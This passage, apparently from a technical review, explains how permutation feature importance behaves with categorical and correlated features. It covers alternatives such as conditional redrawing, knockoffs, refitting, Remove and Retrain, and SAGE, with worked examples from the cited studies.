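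The solution is to disturb all the columns of a categorical feature together, copying the whole set from one other row. Housing then scores 0.44 under either coding. Fisher and colleagues' definition of model reliance covers this case, because it allows the feature of interest to consist of several columns. Retraining methods can use the same grouping, a version that Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) call leave-one-group-out in *xplainfi*.

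It is often easier to shuffle the category before the software encodes it. In one of scikit-learn's examples, the encoder is part of the fitted model, so the permutation function can shuffle the original column and the model then encodes the shuffled values. The same approach works for other derived columns. Gelman distinguishes inputs, such as height and sex, from the predictors computed from them, such as their product, and rescales the inputs before recomputing those predictors. If a model contains both age and age squared, shuffling one without the other would produce impossible rows, such as an age of 30 with a squared age of 4,900.

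A full flip has no obvious equivalent for a categorical feature with more than two levels, because no level has a single opposite. Shuffling still works and changes a share 1 − Σp_k² of the rows, where p_k is the prevalence of level k. With two levels, this reduces to 2p(1 − p). The share is 95 percent for twenty equally common levels, compared with 50 percent for an evenly split binary feature, so shuffling a feature with many levels has more opportunity to affect the loss. This needn't be a bias, since people do differ more often on such a feature.

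Neural networks often convert each level of a category into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In a forum discussion called *Feature importance in deep learning*, one user reported that nearly all the top features in a network were categories, while continuous features the user knew were important ranked near the bottom. Reducing the maximum embedding length from 600 numbers to 10 made the gap much smaller. The user reasoned that shuffling a category disturbs dozens of the network's inputs, while shuffling a continuous feature disturbs only one. This is a single anecdote, and the shorter embeddings also required a new network, which may have relied less on the categories. It would help to compare how far the predictions move when each feature is shuffled, and to check whether the two networks predict held-out rows equally well.

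## Why do correlated features distort the scores?

Correlation between features distorts permutation scores in two ways. A model can rely partly on each of several features that carry the same information, which gives each one a low score. Shuffling one feature but not the others also creates rows unlike any in the training data, where the model may predict badly, and this usually raises the score. Molnar and colleagues call these the problems of attribution and extrapolation. The two problems can have opposite effects, and researchers have reported scores for correlated features that are too high as well as scores that are too low.

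### Shared credit

The bank's table lists income twice, per month and per year. Suppose f is linear and, with both columns in the same unit, splits a total coefficient of β equally between them. Each column then has a coefficient of β/2, so by the linear-model formula, shuffling one column alone gives a score of a quarter of 2β²Var(x). Shuffling both columns together, so that each applicant gets both incomes from the same other person, gives the full 2β²Var(x). The two separate scores therefore add up to only half of income's importance to the model. If ten copies of income shared β equally, each would score a hundredth of the full amount.

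The split need not be equal, because the columns are identical and any two coefficients that add up to β give the same prediction for every real applicant. The table shows the scores as multiples of 2β²Var(x).

| Coefficients (monthly, yearly) | Monthly score | Yearly score | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5β and 0.5β | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| β and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3β and −2β | 9 | 4 | 1 |

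These models differ only on rows where the two incomes disagree, so real data can't distinguish them. The training algorithm determines which one results. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work that found the selection to be random. Elastic net, a close relative, spreads the coefficient across the group. Switching between the two methods can move income far down the ranking while barely changing any prediction.

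Features don't have to be identical to share credit. Gregorutti and colleagues consider p features with a variance of 1, where each has a covariance of τ with the outcome and a correlation of c with each of the others. The best linear model gives each feature a score of

2 × (τ / (1 − c + pc))².

They found that random forests' average scores closely followed this formula when τ was 0.7, c was 0.5 and the groups had 2 to 62 features. The formula gives each feature a score of 0.44 in a group of two and 0.001 in a group of 62, although the 62 features together explain 96 percent of the outcome's variance.

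Features outside a correlated group can score higher than features inside it that are more strongly related to the outcome. In another of their examples, two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each correlated feature a score of 0.27 and each independent feature a score of 0.72. If the analyst deletes one of the correlated features and refits the model, the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest of the remaining features. An analyst who deleted the lowest-scoring features without recomputing the scores could remove both correlated features.

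Negative correlation has the opposite effect, raising the scores. If two features have a correlation of −0.9 and each has a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome, each gets a coefficient of 2 and a score of 8. Without the correlation, each would score 0.08. The outcome depends on the sum of two features that nearly cancel, so predicting it takes both. Shuffling one removes the cancellation and raises the variance of the predictions from 0.8 to 8, although the outcome has a variance of only 1.

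### Pregnant men and other improbable rows

Hooker and colleagues illustrate extrapolation with a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Suppose a table has 500 men and 500 women, and 40 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column leaves about 20 pregnant women and creates about 20 pregnant men. The model still returns a prediction for each of these men, but nothing in the training data constrains that prediction.

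Rows with unrealistic feature combinations are harder to spot when the features are continuous. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. Among rows with the same x₂, x₁ has a mean of 0.9x₂ and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. A shuffled value of x₁ is unrelated to x₂, so its difference from 0.9x₂ has a variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The root-mean-square difference is √1.81 = 1.35, or 3.1 of these conditional standard deviations. If noise with standard deviation s is added to the original x₁ instead, the variance is only 0.19 + s².

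| Disturbance of x₁ | Typical distance, in conditional standard deviations | Rows more than 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.27% |
| Noise, s = 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.35% |
| Noise, s = 1 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Shuffling | 3.1 | 33% |

So a third of the shuffled rows are as improbable as the most extreme 0.3 percent of the real ones. The problem grows quickly with the correlation. The typical distance after shuffling rises from 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 to 10 at 0.99.

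Small noise largely avoids extrapolation here, although it measures only how the model responds to small changes. It doesn't correct for shared credit. When f splits β equally between the two income columns, adding noise to one gives a score of β²s²/4, while adding the same noise to both gives β²s², so the factor of four remains. If the columns are exact duplicates, even small noise causes extrapolation, because any noise makes them differ.

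### A simulation with a known answer

Extrapolation does no harm if the model happens to be right about the improbable rows. Hooker and colleagues tested how often that is so by simulating outcomes from a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All ten features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They were independent, except that x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 in half of the experiment. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on each data set of 2,000 rows. They shuffled each feature, ranked the ten scores from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. Based on the coefficients, x₆ should rank 1, x₉ should rank 9, x₁₀ should rank 10, and x₁ to x₅ should share ranks 4 to 8.

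With independent features, all three kinds of model gave this order. When the correlation was 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The forests' out-of-bag scores had the same fault. The linear models still ranked every feature correctly.

The linear models were evaluated on the same improbable rows, so those rows can't be the whole explanation. The true relationship in the simulation is linear everywhere, so a linear model fitted where the data lie is also right in the empty regions. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the bias requires both correlated features and a flexible model. Their simulation favours the linear model, which could also extrapolate badly if the true relationship were curved.

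A second version lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, and varied the correlation and the number of rows. In small data sets, even a weak correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. Adding rows removed this effect when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, adding rows reduced it, but the average rank of x₁ and x₂ never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

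Hooker and colleagues worry that analysts who use such rankings to choose features might keep both x₁ and x₂ and discard a stronger independent feature. This is the reverse of the mistake in Gregorutti and colleagues' example.

### What trees and networks predict where there are no data

Hooker and colleagues looked for the cause in forests by simplifying the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ had no effect. They trained 100 forests on 200 rows each. The rows lay along the diagonal of a square, from low values of both features to high values of both, which left the other two corners empty. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ near the diagonal, as they should, but they also depended on x₂ in the empty corners.

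A tree's splits divide the training rows into groups called leaves, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf. Every leaf contains some training rows, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend to the diagonal. For example, the right prediction for a shuffled row with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9 is 0.1. A tree that has split mainly on x₁ puts this row in a leaf with rows from the low end of the diagonal and predicts about 0.1. A tree that has split mainly on x₂ puts it with rows from the high end and predicts about 0.9. If a third of the trees split mainly on x₂ and the rest mainly on x₁, the forest averages their predictions to about 0.37.

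Although x₂ has no effect on the outcome, trees split on it in place of x₁ when the random selection of features at a node leaves x₁ out. This adds little error on real rows, where the two features have nearly the same values. Shuffling x₂ removes that match, so the predictions get worse and x₂ receives a positive importance score.

This doesn't explain why x₁ and x₂ both scored too high in the ten-feature simulation, where they had equal effects. Hooker and colleagues add that correlated features rise and fall together, which strengthens their joint signal. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of x₁ + x₂ is nearly twice what it would be if they were independent. The trees therefore split on the pair more often.

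Neural networks make less predictable errors than tree-based models. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same kind of two-feature data and found that predictions varied much more between networks away from the diagonal than near it. They suspect that the networks behave like high-degree polynomials, which swing widely outside the range of their data. In a corner with no data, one network may predict too high a value and another too low, but under squared loss both errors raise the score, so averaging the scores over many networks doesn't remove the bias.

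Hooker and colleagues also trained a forest on real data to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They compared the usual out-of-bag permutation scores with scores from retraining the forest after each shuffle. Most features ranked similarly under both, but temperature ranked high by permutation and low after retraining. Temperature probably shares information with other features, such as the season. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest permutation scores might have chosen temperature instead of the year, which Hooker and colleagues warn could harm later analysis. However, the true importance is unknown here, and retraining tests whether a new forest could do without temperature, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the permutation score was wrong about the original forest.

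### How forests come to prefer correlated features

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already traced part of the problem to how trees grow. They simulated a linear outcome from twelve features. The first four were correlated at 0.9 with one another and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect.

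At the first split of a tree, the algorithm evaluates each feature separately. The fourth feature has no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with the outcome is about 0.79 because it is correlated with three features that do have an effect. The fifth, with a coefficient of −5, has a correlation of only −0.36. When each node could choose among several features, the trees used the third and fourth features for their first split more often than the fifth and sixth. Shuffling features near the root redirects the most rows, so this preference also affects the scores.

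Strobl and colleagues compare the effect to a study of hospitals in which those with more surgical complications also had more deaths. The association disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were, since hospitals with many severe cases have more of both. In the same way, a tree that hasn't yet split on severity can split on the complication rate because it is associated with deaths, even though severity explains that association.

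The other cause they identify is the shuffling itself, which makes a column independent of the other features as well as the outcome. They treat the score as a test of whether the original column had both kinds of independence. A positive score could then mean only that the feature is correlated with other features, which is not what the analyst wants to know. This account seems too strong in general. In a linear model with the right coefficients, the fourth feature scores exactly zero despite its correlations. Correlation among the features can raise a score only if the model uses the feature.

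The combined effect was still large in these forests, where correlated features scored far higher than their coefficients warranted. It was greatest when each node could split on only one randomly chosen feature, because a correlated feature then never competes with the feature it stands in for. Scores for correlated features therefore depend on the number of features considered at each split, which analysts usually choose for accuracy.

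Strobl and colleagues found a milder version of this distortion in real data. They used 104 chemical properties to predict whether 310 short protein fragments bind to a target. Ordinary shuffling ranked two of the properties 8th and 9th and a third 11th. When they shuffled only among similar rows, the third property rose to 7th, ahead of the other two at 8th and 9th. The two it overtook were correlated with influential properties, while the third was correlated only with properties that had no influence.

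### Why studies report both inflated and diluted scores

An earlier study by Nicodemus and Malley found that forests prefer uncorrelated features, which seemed to contradict Strobl and colleagues. To resolve this, Nicodemus, Malley, Strobl and colleagues repeated the twelve-feature simulation in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), using 500 data sets of 2,000 rows and forests of 5,000 trees. Both findings held. Trees favoured correlated features at the first split, but once a tree has split on one of them, the others add little, so over all splits the forests chose the strong uncorrelated features slightly more often.

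When the simulation was rerun with every coefficient set to zero, the correlated features lost their advantage even at the first split, and their permutation scores exceeded those of the uncorrelated features by only about 0.014. Correlation therefore inflates the scores substantially only when at least some of the correlated features affect the outcome.

Even a bias this small can cause false positives in a significance test. *ShadowVIMP* (2026) reports tests of two programs, Boruta and rfvimptest, on data with uninformative correlated features like these. Both programs compare each feature's score with the scores of scrambled copies, which lack the original correlations and score zero on average. Boruta wrongly selected the correlated features 37 percent of the time and rfvimptest 32 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the uncorrelated ones.

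Whether a score is inflated or diluted also depends on what it is compared with. For the twelve-feature simulation, the linear-model formula gives two possible standards: the feature's score in the correct model with all twelve features, and its score in the best linear model that uses that feature alone.

| Feature | Coefficient | Correlated with others | Score in the full model | Score in a model of its own |
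|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | yes | 50 | 255 |
| x₃ | 2 | yes | 8 | 242 |
| x₄ | 0 | yes | 0 | 233 |
| x₅ | −5 | no | 50 | 50 |
| x₇ | −2 | no | 8 | 8 |

Nicodemus and colleagues found that the forests' scores fell between these two extremes. Any score between 0 and 233 for x₄ is too high as a measure of its coefficient and too low as a measure of how well it predicts by itself. Hooker and colleagues, like Strobl and colleagues, kept the coefficients fixed and found inflation. Gregorutti and colleagues found dilution because they kept each feature's association with the outcome fixed, so the coefficients shrank as the correlation rose. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023), a study of organ transplants, warns of both errors. As an example of misleadingly low scores, it cites Bradley Efron's work on gene activity in prostate cancer, where many different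 combinations of genes predicted the disease.

### When the model is exactly right

Correlation can distort the scores even if the model makes no mistakes on improbable rows. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what a forest's permutation score approaches as the number of rows grows, assuming that the forest learns the true relationship and that the data cover every combination of feature values. For the usual score, the limit is the sum of three terms:

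- the feature's total index, which is the variance it explains that no other feature can
- the total index it would have if it were independent of the other features
- a third term, which is zero for independent features and grows with dependence.

The first two terms are equal when the features are independent, which gives the familiar factor of two. Bénard and colleagues found no clear interpretation for the third term.

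The product of two features, f = x₁x₂, shows how much this third term can matter. Let both be standard normal with correlation ρ, and let f predict perfectly. The three terms for x₁ are 1 − ρ², 1 and 3ρ². With independent features the score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19 + 1 + 2.43 = 3.62. The variance that only x₁ can explain has fallen by four fifths, yet its score has nearly doubled, and two thirds of the new score comes from the term without an interpretation. (The outcome's variance has also risen, from 1 to 1.81, so relative to that variance the score hasn't changed.)

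The R package randomForestSRC has an option to shuffle a feature separately for each tree but compute the loss for the whole forest, which removes the middle term. Two packages can therefore rank correlated features differently, no matter how much data the analyst has.

Bénard and colleagues show that permutation importance converges. For an additive model, its limit is twice the variance of the feature's own curve, however correlated the features are, which is a reasonable quantity to measure. The limit becomes hard to interpret when features are correlated and also interact, and even convergence is in doubt when some combinations of feature values don't occur in the data. Their result supports a narrower criticism than the one in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which dismisses permutation importance as a heuristic that doesn't converge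 to any meaningful quantity in the population.

### True to the model or true to the data?

All these criticisms assume that the analyst wants to learn about the world. For an auditor who cares about unusual rows, a high score for a correlated feature can be correct. In the two-feature experiment, x₂ had no effect on the outcome, but the forests responded to it. Suppose x₁ were income and x₂ were membership of a group that earns less on average. A high-earning member of that group would be an unusual applicant, and a forest like these might underestimate that person's ability to repay, which the auditor should want the score to reveal.

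Hooker and colleagues accept the distinction. They say that they are concerned with statistical inference, not a "model audit", and that the right summary depends on the application. An earlier version of their work, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), called the methods flawed without this qualification.

Chen and colleagues describe the same choice for Shapley values, which can be true to the model or true to the data. The version that is true to the model breaks the correlations among features, as shuffling does. They consider this version best for most uses of explanation methods, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. They illustrate the opposite case, where the goal is to learn about the data, with the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the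 sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking the genes by the version that is true to the data found more of the 40 than ranking them by the version that is true to the model.

Shared credit helped in that experiment. When Chen and colleagues replaced lasso with elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the version that is true to the model also found more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather see several related candidates than one arbitrary representative. Nicodemus and colleagues make a similar case for genetic studies, where markers close together on the chromosome are correlated. High scores for a whole cluster can help locate the gene responsible, even if most markers in the cluster have no effect. A 2014 letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, likewise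 describes a high score for a merely correlated feature as "not outright wrong", though it may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions of Shapley values controversial, and compares them on four prediction tasks using US census data.

The auditor's defence of shuffling has limits. The bank may have to assess a real applicant whose income is unusual for their group, but an applicant whose monthly and yearly incomes contradict each other is probably a data error. Shuffling averages over both kinds of row and makes them far more common than they are in practice. Shuffling may also be open to manipulation. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who distorted the results of two popular explanation methods by changing a model's predictions only on unrealistic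 inputs. A developer could try the same with permutation scores without changing any decision about a real applicant.

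## Can the distortion be avoided, and what do the alternatives measure?

An analyst who wants to learn about the world, not just audit one model, needs a score that doesn't depend on predictions for impossible cases such as pregnant men. One way to get it is to replace each value with one that could plausibly occur in that row. Another is to train a new model without the feature, so that no model has to predict for rows unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues recommend both approaches, but note in their paper's title that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The first approach needs a model of how the feature depends on the others, and the second needs a new predictor.

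### Redrawing a feature to fit its row

Conditional importance is the rise in loss when the analyst redraws a feature from its distribution given the other features and runs the new rows through the same model f. For example, when the analyst redraws weight, a person who is 190 centimetres tall gets the weight of someone else of that height. With many features, no two rows match exactly, so every practical method approximates the conditional distribution.

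Strobl and colleagues' method for forests uses the trees to find similar rows. For each tree, it collects the points where the tree splits on the related features, uses them to divide the rows into groups, and shuffles the feature of interest only within each group.

Coarse cells remove only part of the distortion. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and f = x₁ + x₂ predicts perfectly. Ordinary shuffling gives x₁ a score of 2, and an exact conditional redraw gives it 0.38. Shuffling x₁ within two cells, split at the median of x₂, gives 0.97. Four equal cells give 0.61 and ten give 0.45. But cutting each of ten other features into four parts makes more than a million cells, and a row alone in its cell keeps its own value.

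Debeer and Strobl revised the method in 2020. Their program conditions on another feature only if it is related strongly enough to the feature of interest, and they treat the threshold for this as a way to move between marginal and conditional importance. Their version is also faster and more stable, but it still works only for tree-based models. *Relative feature importance*, which Burk and colleagues include in their software, offers a similar choice for any model by letting the analyst name the features to condition on. Naming none gives ordinary permutation importance, and naming all the others gives conditional importance.

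Fisher and colleagues' residual method also works with any f. The analyst trains a second model to predict the feature from the other features, shuffles its errors (the residuals) among the rows, and adds each residual to the prediction for its new row. In the example above, the second model predicts x₁ as 0.9x₂, and the method gives exactly 0.38.

Permuting the residuals works there because they have the same spread at every value of x₂. If incomes vary more among older applicants, young applicants will receive residuals that are too large. The problem is worse for binary features. An applicant whose predicted chance of an earlier default is 0.15 might receive a residual of 0.94 from someone else, which gives a value of 1.09 for a flag that can only be 0 or 1.

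### Redrawing through normal scores

Borgonovo and colleagues show that residual shuffling can leave the range of the data even for continuous features. With two features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and strongly correlated, some of the new values fell outside that range. Their remedy is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each value in every column with its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
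2. Predict the normal scores of the chosen feature from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert each result back to the value at the same percentile of the original column.

For example, an income at the 90th percentile has a normal score of 1.28. If the score predicted from the other features is 0.90, the residual is 0.38. If the shuffle replaces that residual with −0.50, the new score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the applicant receives the income at about the 66th percentile. Converting the score back to an income always gives a value within the column's observed range.

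Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means their normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. A yes/no feature doesn't fit this scheme well because a column with two values can't have a smooth range of percentiles.

They also apply the same conversion to knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians designed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries, but an analyst can also replace a feature with its knockoff and measure the rise in loss.

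Borgonovo and colleagues tested both methods on Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature formula. The exact conditional score of x₁ and x₂ is 0.167 when they are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. At the higher correlation, ordinary shuffling gave them scores near 0.167 in linear models and neural networks, and higher scores in forests. Both new methods came close to 0.033 for the linear models and networks. Their results varied more for the forests, which also predicted less accurately. A third proposal, based on changes in the prediction over short steps, gave values far from the exact ones.

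This was a favourable test, because the simulated features had a Gaussian copula by design. The results were less reassuring when Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to 506 rows of real house-price data from Boston, where the variance of the prices was 84. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave a score of about 220, so some predictions for the shuffled rows must have been far off. Shuffling residuals on the normal scale cut the score to 0.72, while knockoffs cut it only to 54. The two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Forest scores changed much less, probably because a forest can't predict a price outside the range of its training data.

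Burk and colleagues' software offers other ways to redraw a feature, including one based on random forests that handles a mixture of numbers and categories. In one of their examples, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. For random forests, shuffling and knockoffs gave these scores:

| Feature | Shuffling | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 |
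| x₂ | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 |

Knockoffs nearly eliminated the score of x₂ and halved that of x₁, while the independent x₃ barely changed. However, conditional scores depend on the redrawing method. When Burk and colleagues compared two programs on bicycle rental data, the permutation scores agreed closely, but the conditional scores for year and working day did not. Both programs treated these categories as normally distributed numbers, probably in slightly different ways.

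### Refitting without the feature

Refitting importance is the rise in loss when a new model is trained without the feature. The simplest version deletes the column and retrains, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Another version shuffles the column before retraining, to keep the number of inputs the same. A third redraws the column from its conditional distribution and then retrains.

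Retraining takes a lot of computation. Scoring 20 features requires 20 extra models, or 100 if the analyst trains five for each feature to average out training randomness. The scores also measure how well the same algorithm predicts when trained without the feature, so they no longer describe the original f.

Hooker and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, refitting and conditional redrawing measure the same quantity, up to a factor of two, if the models learn the true average outcome. That quantity is the feature's total index, the variance in the outcome that the feature explains beyond what the other features can. Dropping the feature and refitting gives the index itself, while conditional redrawing gives twice the index because the original model uses the redrawn values as if they were real, as it does after ordinary shuffling.

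In the example with f = x₁ + x₂, the total index of x₁ is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The scores below apply to either feature.

| Correlation | Shuffling | Conditional redraw | Drop and refit | Drop both and refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The conditional score is 19 percent of the permutation score at a correlation of 0.9, and 2 percent at 0.99. The two features together still explain everything, so an analyst who deleted both because each scored near zero would lose the entire signal.

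Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect. In a linear model, dividing the conditional score by twice the feature's conditional variance recovers the squared coefficient, but this correction isn't exact for other models. The most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and retrain. Single-feature scores can't replace this check because they don't determine the pair's score.

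### When useless features look significant

Another weakness of refitting is that adding columns of pure random noise can improve predictions, as Mentch and Zhou (2020) found in *Getting Better from Worse*. They simulated 100 rows with five weakly informative features and used bagging, a kind of random forest in which every node can choose among all the features. When the signal was very weak, adding more than about 25 noise columns made bagging more accurate than the best ordinary random forest they tried.

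The noise columns compete with the real features for splits, so each real feature has less influence on the predictions. This works like ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks coefficients to reduce overfitting. When the signal is weak, trees tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, and shrinking their response to the features can improve predictions overall.

A model can therefore get worse when an analyst removes columns that contain no information. Mentch and Zhou checked whether this would cause a published significance test to rate such columns as important. They trained one set of 500 trees with the uninformative columns and another without them, and compared the errors on new rows. The test should have rated the uninformative columns as important about 5 percent of the time. With many independent noise columns and a weak signal, it did so nearly 30 percent of the time.

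Replacing the columns instead of dropping them solved the problem only when the replacements had the same distribution as the originals. In another experiment, each useless column had a correlation of 0.7 with a real feature, and Mentch and Zhou replaced the useless columns with independent noise, much as shuffling does. The useless columns then tested as important very often, except when the signal was extremely weak. The problem got worse as the number of columns increased, and it did so faster when the signal was stronger.

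Hooker and colleagues later confirmed the problem with actual shuffling. They added useless columns that were correlated with the ten features of their linear formula, shuffled them, and retrained the model. The false alarm rate again rose well above 5 percent. It stayed near 5 percent when they used exact conditional redraws or knockoffs instead of shuffling. They therefore regard redrawing a feature conditionally and then retraining as "essentially the gold standard". However, this method requires both a model for redrawing the feature and a retrained predictor, and the knockoffs in this experiment benefited from all the features being normally distributed.

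Mentch and Zhou object to how the test results are interpreted, not to the tests. The useless columns did improve the predictions, but that doesn't mean they contain information about the outcome. Mentch and Zhou suggest asking whether a feature is "essential", meaning it helps more than a random substitute would. They also warn against treating their false-alarm rates as typical, because the rates depend on the data and the power of the test.

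### Removing pixels from images

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, applied retraining to image networks. (Giles Hooker, cited above for work on extrapolation, is a different researcher.) Many methods are meant to show which pixels matter to a network's answer, and researchers often checked them by blanking out the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. But a photograph with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy could fall because the image looks strange, even if the missing pixels contained little useful information.

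Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with an average colour, then trains a new network from scratch. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On intact images, accuracy was 76.68 percent. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. After retraining on images with the same share replaced, it was 63.53 percent. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

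Sara Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections. Three popular methods did no better than random rankings and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of a ranking did far better. The researchers acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose explanation they wanted to test. Accuracy may also stay high until every copy of some redundant information is gone, as with correlated columns in a table, so they measured accuracy with different shares of the pixels missing.

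The shape of the blanked-out area can reveal an image's class. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and a new network can learn to recognise it. Rong and colleagues demonstrated this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) and found it significant for popular methods on real images. The leak makes a good ranking look bad, because accuracy stays high after the important pixels are removed. Random holes contain no such clue, so the leak may partly explain why some methods did worse than random rankings.

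Rong and colleagues' version of the test fills each hole with noisy blends of the neighbouring pixels, which hides its outline. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another fix, training a network on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so that its training data includes holes and their shapes are not informative.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a separate problem. Blurring a map of important pixels can't add information about how the network works, yet it can improve the map's result in the test. A better result is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the original network more accurately. The test is still widely used for images, text and other data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, describes it as one of the more defensible tests, despite the computation it requires, because it controls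 for unfamiliar inputs.

### Scoring correlated features together

An analyst can score two near-copies jointly instead of choosing between them. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together, as with the bank's two income columns, preserves their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair in f = x₁ + x₂ scores 7.6. Burk and colleagues' software can also redraw a group of features conditionally.

The joint score can't show which member of the group matters. The analyst also has to decide where each group ends, which is difficult when age is correlated with income, income with savings, and savings with house value. Leaving one of these features out of the group brings back improbable rows, while including all of them may produce a single score that covers most of the table.

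Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, proposes a score for each feature that moves its correlated partners along with it. To compute this "Systemic Variable Importance", the program changes feature j and then adjusts every other feature k by

change in x_k = correlation of x_k and x_j × change in x_j.

The program ignores correlations too weak to distinguish from chance. It measures how far the predictions move, not how much the loss rises, and scales the scores to add up to 1. The rule makes sense only if the features share a scale. Otherwise, with a correlation of 0.3, increasing someone's income by 10,000 would add 3,000 years to their age.

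For two standard normal features, the rule creates no improbable rows. Here x₂ is 0.9x₁ plus a remainder, and the rule recalculates the 0.9x₁ term from the new x₁ while keeping the remainder. When x₁ changes by d, f = x₁ + x₂ changes by 1.9d, so a random shuffle gives an average squared change of 7.22 before scaling. Correlation raises this score but lowers conditional importance. The rule can still give binary features impossible values, such as changing a flag from 0 to 0.3.

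Dorador presents the score as a stress test for situations where related inputs change together, and uses it to look for hidden reliance on race or sex. One example predicts applicants' debt-to-income ratio from 2,380 Boston mortgage applications. In a linear model that used an indicator for Black applicants, the indicator received 0.03 percent of the total importance when it was disturbed alone and 1.46 percent when correlated features moved too. In a model that didn't use the indicator, the indicator's systemic score was still 1.11 percent. Measuring absolute instead of squared changes in the predictions raised that figure to 4.19 percent.

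Dorador's conclusion that the second model relies on race indirectly, through features such as credit scores, seems too strong. The result shows that the model uses features correlated with race, but a feature can be correlated with race and still be a legitimate predictor of debt. The importance score can't distinguish such a feature from one that matters only as a stand-in for race. Dorador does say that the importance score reflects the model's behaviour, not causes.

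SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance), which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides the credit among the features instead. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and scores each feature by how much it reduces the loss on average. The scores add up to the model's total improvement over a prediction made without any features. In the example with f = x₁ + x₂, either feature alone explains 3.61 of the total variance of 3.8, so each feature adds 3.61 when it comes first and 0.19 when it comes second, and its score is the average, 1.9. Burk and colleagues explain that SAGE can fill in the missing features from their marginal or conditional distributions. The marginal version still creates improbable rows, and the conditional version needs a model of the features. Exact scores also require evaluating every subset of features, more than a million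 for a table with 20, so programs sample random orders instead.

The table compares the scores for a perfect model of the same pair with those for a second perfect model, f = x₁, in which x₂ has no effect. The systemic scores are average squared changes before scaling, and the SAGE scores use the conditional version.

| Method | Each feature when f = x₁ + x₂ | x₁ when f = x₁ | x₂ when f = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
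| Shuffling | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional redraw | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
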